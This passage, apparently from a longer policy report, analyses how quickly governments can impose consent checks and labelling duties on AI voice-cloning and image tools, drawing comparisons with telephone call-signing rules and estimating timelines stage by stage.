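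The American platform duty would have helped little in January even if it had been in force. Platforms would have had to remove each image within 48 hours of a victim's request, but the tool would have kept making new ones.

### Labels in Europe and California

The European Union and California both chose to make AI output identifiable instead of trying to stop its misuse. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. People and businesses that use those systems to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for art and satire. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

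The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the labelling duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, more than five years later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market six more months, until February 2027, to mark their output. As with call signing, the reason was that companies lacked finished technical standards and guidance. Systems launched after August 2026 would get no extra time. The delay would also have an end date, unlike the FCC's extension for old phone equipment.

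California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. They must build a hidden marker into everything the system produces, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether the company's system made a given file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A second law, signed in October 2025, delayed these duties from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European deadline, and added duties for large platforms from January 2027.

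Labels have the same limit as signatures on phone calls. A label shows which system made a recording but not whether the person whose voice it copies agreed. A fraudster can also use a small or foreign service that falls below California's threshold, or run free software at home. Labels also do little for someone who hears the voice over the phone, because phones don't display them.

### The models withdrawn in June 2026

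The fastest action against an AI company was unrelated to impersonation. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July, 19 days later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this action and OpenAI's agreement to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request as a licensing system in practice. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework with early government access to new models, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

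Export controls were fast because Congress exempted them from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments. The FCC's disclosure rule has been at that stage since 2024. It also helped that the target was a single American company that ran its models on servers it controlled and expected to keep dealing with the government.

The government acted quickly, but a company under such an order gets little of the warning and chance to reply that the FCC must give even a phone company with a false address, and the public learns little about the reasons. The power would also be poorly suited to stopping impersonation, because withdrawing a model takes it away from every honest user, and a government can't recall a voice-cloning program that people have already downloaded.

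### The AI cases by stage

The times in the table start at the first public step by a government body, as in the comparison of countries and industries, so they leave out any earlier period of harm.

| Measure | First public step | In force | Time | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | November 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 3 months | Callers |
| FCC disclosure rule for AI calls | August 2024 | No final rule known | 28 months so far | Callers |
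| FTC liability for suppliers | October 2022 | Set aside in December 2024 | – | Suppliers, including AI firms |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | June 2024 | 19 May 2026 | 23 months | Platforms |
| California labelling | January 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 30 months | Makers of large AI generators |
| EU labelling | April 2021 | 2 August 2026, with a delay proposed for existing systems | 5 years 3 months | AI providers and users |
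| Grok image editing | 2 January 2026 | X changed the feature on 14 January | 12 days | X and xAI |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Immediate | Anthropic |

The three quickest actions in the table all relied on existing powers or on pressure from regulators that already had them. The FCC told callers how an old law applied to them, X removed a function that few people would defend in public, and Anthropic switched off a product. None of these required a company to build something new. Requirements to sign calls, mark images or run a removal desk, which do involve building something new, each took Congress, a state or the EU about two years or more to bring into force.

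### Consent checks and labels in practice

There is little evidence on whether the safeguards work, and most of it predates the new duties. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, published a test of six voice-cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from a publicly available recording, with no evidence that the speaker had agreed.

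Four of the six voice-cloning services tested, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, made it easy to clone a voice without consent. They had no technical check on consent and relied on users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made it harder. Four of the six companies also let people open an account with just a name or an email address, so a fraudster would have left little trace.

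Six products are a small sample, and companies can change their sign-up processes quickly, so the results describe only early 2025. But more than a year after the New Hampshire calls, ElevenLabs was among the four. It had a new policy on public figures but did not generally check that the speaker had agreed. It relied on the customer's word, as Lingo had when it signed Kramer's calls.

Tests of labelling found similar gaps. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts it had put on several large platforms received an AI label. The same month the *Washington Post* uploaded a fake video to eight platforms. The video carried an industry-standard record of its AI origin, but only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few people would look.

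The reporters chose what to post, so the 30% is not an estimate for all AI content online. Their posts do test the platforms' promises, since several had pledged to detect and label such material. Labels were probably missing because each one depends on four steps. The AI tool has to attach a marker, the platform has to preserve it when compressing the file, the platform's software has to read it, and the app has to show it. If tools marked 90% of files and each of the three later steps worked 70% of the time, 31% of posts would end up with a label.

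The European duty and California's 2026 duties apply mainly to the first of those steps. From January 2027, California's second law will require large platforms to check for markers that meet recognised standards and show users what they find. It will also bar them from knowingly removing the information.

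## Estimating how long AI duties will take

The phone companies' record can help predict how long AI duties will take, but only where the same causes delay both industries. Their incentives are much the same, but their technology differs, and that difference could make a fix for AI impersonation either much quicker than call signing or nearly impossible to finish.

### Incentives the two industries share

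Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes a call that Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel about in 2023. Someone who sounded like his son said in tears that he had been in a car accident and was in jail. Schildhorn was ready to send money when his real son called. Neither of them had to be a customer of a voice-cloning company to be targeted, so they could not put pressure on one by taking their business elsewhere. People who answer spoofed calls have the same problem with the company that put the call on the network.

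Lax operators also profit in both industries. Numeracle told the FCC that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A voice-cloning service collects its subscription fee whether or not the customer has the right to clone the voice. In the Consumer Reports test of March 2025, four of the six services required customers to do little more than tick a box, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

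Abuse moves to the operators with the weakest controls in both telephony and voice cloning, but this matters more for voice cloning. Each phone company that signs its calls adds some value to the system even if others don't, whereas a fraudster needs only one voice-cloning service that doesn't check for consent. If five of six services check, the sixth may gain customers, and victims are little better off unless that service is hard to find or its voices are unconvincing. Checking voluntarily is therefore a poor business decision for the first service to do it, and a rule that covers most services may still leave most victims unprotected.

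### Why AI duties could come sooner

A phone call passes through several companies, and any of them can lose the signature. A hosted voice-cloning service makes the voice on its own servers, so one company can check for consent before producing anything and can update the service for every customer at once. X had similar control when it changed Grok's image editing in January.

Voice cloning also involves fewer companies. The FCC oversees thousands of phone companies, but a regulator could start on voice cloning by writing to the four services that relied on the customer's word. Nobody seems to have published reliable market shares, so those four services' share of the problem is hard to estimate.

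Consent checks also already exist, so a regulator wouldn't have to wait for someone to invent one, whereas phone companies had no common signing standard until 2018. Descript made customers read and record a consent statement before it would clone a voice. In October 2025 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, published example code for a "voice consent gate" in *Voice Cloning with Consent*. These checks are imperfect. Consumer Reports found that Descript's was easy to bypass, according to IT Brew.

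### Why they could take longer

Open-weight models pose the greatest difficulty, because their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. A developer can build a consent check into the software around such a model, but a user who controls the code can remove it. Phone companies never had this problem, because anyone calling the public still needs a phone company to carry the call.

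A regulator also has no register of AI providers such as voice-cloning companies, so it can't easily notify them all of a duty, count how many comply, or expel the ones that don't. Phone providers do register. The FCC defended its detailed proposals on upstream checks partly by arguing that it is more practical to investigate providers, since the United States had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024 but fewer than 11,000 registered providers.

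Expulsion would also need someone to enforce it. Other phone companies can refuse a provider's calls, but a cloned voice is a sound file or live audio stream that can reach the victim through any phone company or messaging app. App stores, payment firms and cloud hosts could refuse to deal with a lax voice-cloning service, but they have no duty to do so comparable to the phone companies' duty to block calls.

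Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a check. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* recommended a technical mechanism to confirm the speaker's consent. According to Axios, its suggestions included a unique recorded statement for each clone and watermarks in the finished audio. Regulators would have to set how closely the voice in the statement must match the voice in the sample, and how often the check may fail. They would also need to make an exception for people who can no longer speak and want to rebuild their voice from old recordings. These people have every right to the voice but can't read a statement aloud. Like the domestic violence shelters in the argument over spoofing, they have a legitimate use that a strict rule could block.

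Disputes over free speech add to the delay. The NO FAKES Act, a US Senate bill, would give people an intellectual property right in their voice and likeness and ban products and services primarily designed to make unauthorised deepfakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026, though senators from both parties raised concerns about speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). YouTube and TikTok supported the bill, but NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, argued that it would reward platforms for removing lawful material.

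On 30 September Senator Ted Cruz, who had concerns in June, blocked a bill on the Senate floor that would let people sue over AI deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) described it as the signature bill of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, so it was apparently the one the committee had voted on 104 days earlier. His objection alone was enough to stop it that day.

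Even if the NO FAKES Act passed, it might not require consent checks. Most voice-cloning services sell narration and audio editing, so they could argue that they are not "primarily designed" for unauthorised copies. Penalties could still push some of them to check, though a service that expected to win that argument would have less reason to. According to the law firm CMS, a company in breach could owe $25,000 per work, with a cap of $750,000 for an offending product or service.

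State and federal law may also conflict. Tennessee created its own right to a person's voice in 2024. Blackburn's office said in June that she was negotiating a package with the White House that would override some state AI and child safety laws, according to Roll Call. A single national rule would be easier to follow than fifty state rules, and it could speed up coverage once it existed. During the negotiations, however, companies have a reason to delay building anything to comply with state rules that Congress may override. The FCC raised the same question for phones in May 2026, when it asked whether to override state rules on caller ID authentication.

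### A consent check, stage by stage

Suppose that a government wanted every commercial voice-cloning service to verify the speaker's consent by technical means instead of taking the customer's word. The total wait is

T = P + R + D + C,

where P is the time to obtain the legal power, R the time to write the rule or order, D the time from then until companies must comply, and C the time from the deadline until most users or most output are covered. The figures below are estimates. Each one borrows its length from something that happened in another case, and the clock starts when a government sets out to impose the duty.

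| Stage, in months | Existing power, a few firms | New statute and rulemaking | Small hosted tools under the same statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power (P) | 0 | 11 to 29 | 11 to 29 |
| Rule or order (R) | 0.4 to 7 | 3 to 26 | 3 to 26 |
| Deadline (D) | 0 to 4 | 3 to 15 | 27 to 39 |
| Coverage (C) | 0 to 2 | 2 to 24 | 24 or more |
| Estimated total | 0.4 to 13 | 19 to 94 | 65 or more |
| Estimated date, starting in December 2026 | December 2026 to January 2028 | July 2028 to October 2034 | May 2032 or later |

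**Existing power over a few firms.** Consumer Reports argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law, and the FTC similarly maintained in 2024 that supplying the means of deception was illegal. If they are right, the FTC could press the four services to settle. The estimate for an order ranges from twelve days, the time X took to act over Grok, to seven months, the time between the New Hampshire calls and Lingo Telecom's settlement. The four months for the deadline are based on the notice Google and Yahoo gave bulk email senders, and the two months for coverage are based on the time between their deadline and when Google began rejecting some of the mail that failed to comply.

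The twelve-day figure is probably too optimistic. X faced several governments and a public scandal involving images of children, whereas victims of voice cloning tend to come forward one at a time. A company could also fight instead of settling. Eight states took from 2020 to March 2023 to win judgments against the robocaller John Spiller, and a contested case that long would bring the total to more than three years.

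A bigger problem is that no regulator has to open a case. Consumer Reports published its assessment on 10 March 2025. Almost 21 months have passed since then, which is already longer than the whole estimate, and no regulator appears to have brought such a case against a voice-cloning company.

**A new statute with a rulemaking.** The estimate for obtaining legal power runs from 11 months, the time Congress took to pass the Take It Down Act, to 29 months, the time from the FCC's docket on call authentication to the TRACED Act. The FCC then wrote its call-signing rule in three months, but the FTC took 26 months to finish its ban on impersonating governments and businesses. For the deadline, the FCC's rule on access to phone numbers took effect three months after the vote, while large phone companies had 15 months to start signing calls. The longest time for coverage is about two years, which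 the seven largest carriers took to sign 85% of the traffic between them.

The extremes of this range are unlikely, because they require every stage to go well or every stage to go badly. A more typical path might combine the Take It Down Act's eleven months in Congress with the FCC's record on third-party signing, which took twenty months to reach a vote and ten more to apply. With two months for coverage, the estimate is

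11 + 20 + 10 + 2 = 43 months,

or July 2030. The mandate lag, counted from the New Hampshire calls in January 2024, would be about five and a half years, against nine years and three months for call signing. This is a real improvement, if not a very impressive one.

This estimate uses only rules that were completed, which biases it towards shorter times. Neither of the two federal proposals closest to a consent duty has become a final rule. The FTC set aside its clause on suppliers after 26 months, and the FCC's proposal on disclosing AI calls has been pending for 28 months. So 43 months is better read as the wait if the effort succeeds, which it may not.

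**Small and open-weight tools.** Passing the law and writing the rule would take as long as before, but small firms usually get more time to comply. Small phone companies had 27 or 39 months from the FCC's order, depending on whether they owned network equipment. A regulator that gave no extra time, as Canada's did when it refused to exempt small phone companies, could take two years off the low estimate. The coverage figure is based on email, where just under half of leading domains had a DMARC record after two years of growth. Coverage may be even lower, since only about a fifth of the traffic between smaller phone carriers was signed three years after their last deadline.

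The estimate for open-weight tools has no end date. The closest precedent is the filtering of traffic with false internet addresses, which many networks still did not do 19 years after engineers recommended it. Those networks had known owners, whereas someone who runs a voice model at home may never hear of the rule, and a fraudster would ignore it.

The gap between the columns could make the duty ineffective. A regulator might succeed against the largest services within a year, only for fraudsters to move to tools it can't reach until 2032, or ever. The duty might still be worthwhile, because many fraudsters are not technically skilled, and a convenient, well-known service is easier to misuse than a model that needs a powerful computer and some setup. It's uncertain how many would give up instead of switching, and the evidence from phones and bank cards isn't encouraging.

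### What a delay costs when AI moves quickly

A slow rule does less damage if the thing it regulates stays the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the AI evaluation group METR, found that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's measure, known as the time horizon, is the time a skilled person needs for a software task that the model solves half the time. The FCC's rule on third-party signing took 301 days, or 9.9 months, to go from the vote to taking effect. At the METR rate, that wait would span

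9.9 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 2.75 doublings,

so the task length would grow almost sevenfold between the vote and the first day of compliance.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, which METR had treated as precisely known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally robust, the 301 days contain between 2.5 and 3.1 doublings. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

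In the other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether the doublings are equal steps. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that moving from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute ones was much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The calculation therefore gives a reliable pace for the trend but only a vague idea of how much more capable a model becomes with each doubling.

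It also measures software work, not impersonation. A longer time horizon doesn't make a cloned voice more convincing, and voice cloning already needed little improvement. Hugging Face wrote in 2025 that a few seconds of recorded speech were enough to make almost anyone's voice say almost anything. The dangerous ability that a consent rule addresses therefore came before the rule. The software trend probably matters more for the other tasks in an impersonation scam, such as finding victims, setting up accounts and running many conversations at once.

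The trend should also shorten the time companies need to comply. Adding a consent check to a hosted service is software work, which should get faster as models take on longer tasks. Fifteen months was reasonable for phone companies that had to change switches in thousands of places, but it would be hard to justify for a company that could write, test and release a check with the same tools it sells access to. Better models don't shorten procedural steps such as a sixty-day comment period, so procedure is likely to make up a growing share of the delay over time.

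If task length doubled every 3.6 months, it would double about twelve times over the 43-month path, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. That extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it is a good reason to define a duty by results, such as how often an outside tester can clone a voice without permission, instead of by a method that may be useless by 2030.

### Proposals for faster rules

Congress could skip the rulemaking by writing the duty into the statute, as it did in the Take It Down Act, which reached its compliance date 23 months after the bill was introduced. With two months added for coverage, a consent law on the same model would take an estimated 25 months instead of 43. But Congress is slow to correct mistakes. If the consent requirement turned out to shut out people who have lost their voices, an agency could amend its rule, while Congress would have to pass another law.

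A regulator that already has general authority over a service can act as soon as it finds a fault. Finland's phone regulator gave companies 46 days between adopting its rule and the start of landline blocking. An AI regulator with a similar power could order a hosted service to add a check within weeks. The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic was even faster, but it also showed a danger of such powers, because the public learned little about the reasons for it.

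The due process objection is serious but not decisive, since in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's way of issuing fines. The Congressional Research Service cited a brief that counted at least eleven other federal statutes with similar procedures, and suggested that Congress could copy the FCC's approach. It also described bills that would let a company choose between an agency hearing and a federal court.

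Those arrangements concern fines. An order to add a consent check is closer to an injunction, which courts have traditionally granted without a jury, so the Seventh Amendment is probably less of an obstacle to it. The company would still need notice, reasons and a quick appeal. A sensible safeguard would be to have the order lapse after, say, ninety days unless the regulator had held a hearing and confirmed it. The regulator would then lose the order if it acted too slowly, whereas its delays now rarely have consequences for it.

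**Interim rules.** American agencies can issue a rule first and take comments afterwards if they have "good cause", an exception that courts interpret narrowly. A general interim rule would save most of the twenty months in the typical path. But comments taken before a rule is issued catch errors. The FCC learned from the shelters' representatives, who wrote in, that shelters need to hide their numbers. An interim rule can also stay in force after it is no longer needed, as the FCC's extension for companies without signing tokens did for five years, so it should have an end date from the start.

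The FCC's May 2026 proposal would require a phone company to investigate an upstream provider before signing or renewing a contract with it, and again whenever the company receives evidence about that provider. Companies would have six months after the rules took effect to review the providers they already served. A voice-cloning law could also base some duties on evidence. Every service would keep basic records, and a service would have to add a strict consent check once investigators had traced a certain number of fraudulent clones to it.

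This would spare careful companies from unnecessary work, and the rule would already exist when the harm appeared. But somebody has to be harmed before the duty begins, and the regulator has to be able to count the harm. Pindrop traced the fake Biden recording to ElevenLabs within days, but no body routinely traces cloned voices as the Industry Traceback Group does calls. A simple count would also penalise popular services and those whose output is easiest to identify, while a service that removed every identifying feature from its audio might never reach the threshold. A rate, such as traced clones per million made, would be fairer to large services but wouldn't help with those that make their audio hard to trace.

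Even the FCC's faster measures are slow to take effect. The agency proposed that the May 2026 rules take effect at the later of twelve months after publication or thirty days after approval of the paperwork, and asked whether small providers should have longer. An evidence trigger is of little use in the first year if the duty it triggers isn't yet in force.

A rule that a large company can meet with a week's work may be too much for a three-person firm, and a few big services might welcome it for that reason. The software for consent checks is probably a minor expense, since example code is free. The larger burdens are likely to be turning away honest customers, answering their complaints, and keeping proof of consent. Keeping that proof is also risky, because voice recordings linked to names would be valuable to the people the rule is meant to stop. The FCC acknowledged a similar danger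 when it wrote that its rules should not create new risks by making companies collect sensitive data without safeguards.

Exempting small firms would avoid these costs, but fraudsters could then use the exempt services. California's labelling law leaves out AI generators with a million or fewer monthly users. That threshold is defensible for labels but would be a bad one for voice cloning, because one customer of a tiny service can call thousands of people. It would be better to apply the same requirements to every commercial service and make compliance cheap, for instance by providing a free, publicly tested consent tool and letting companies delete the recording once an auditor has confirmed the match.
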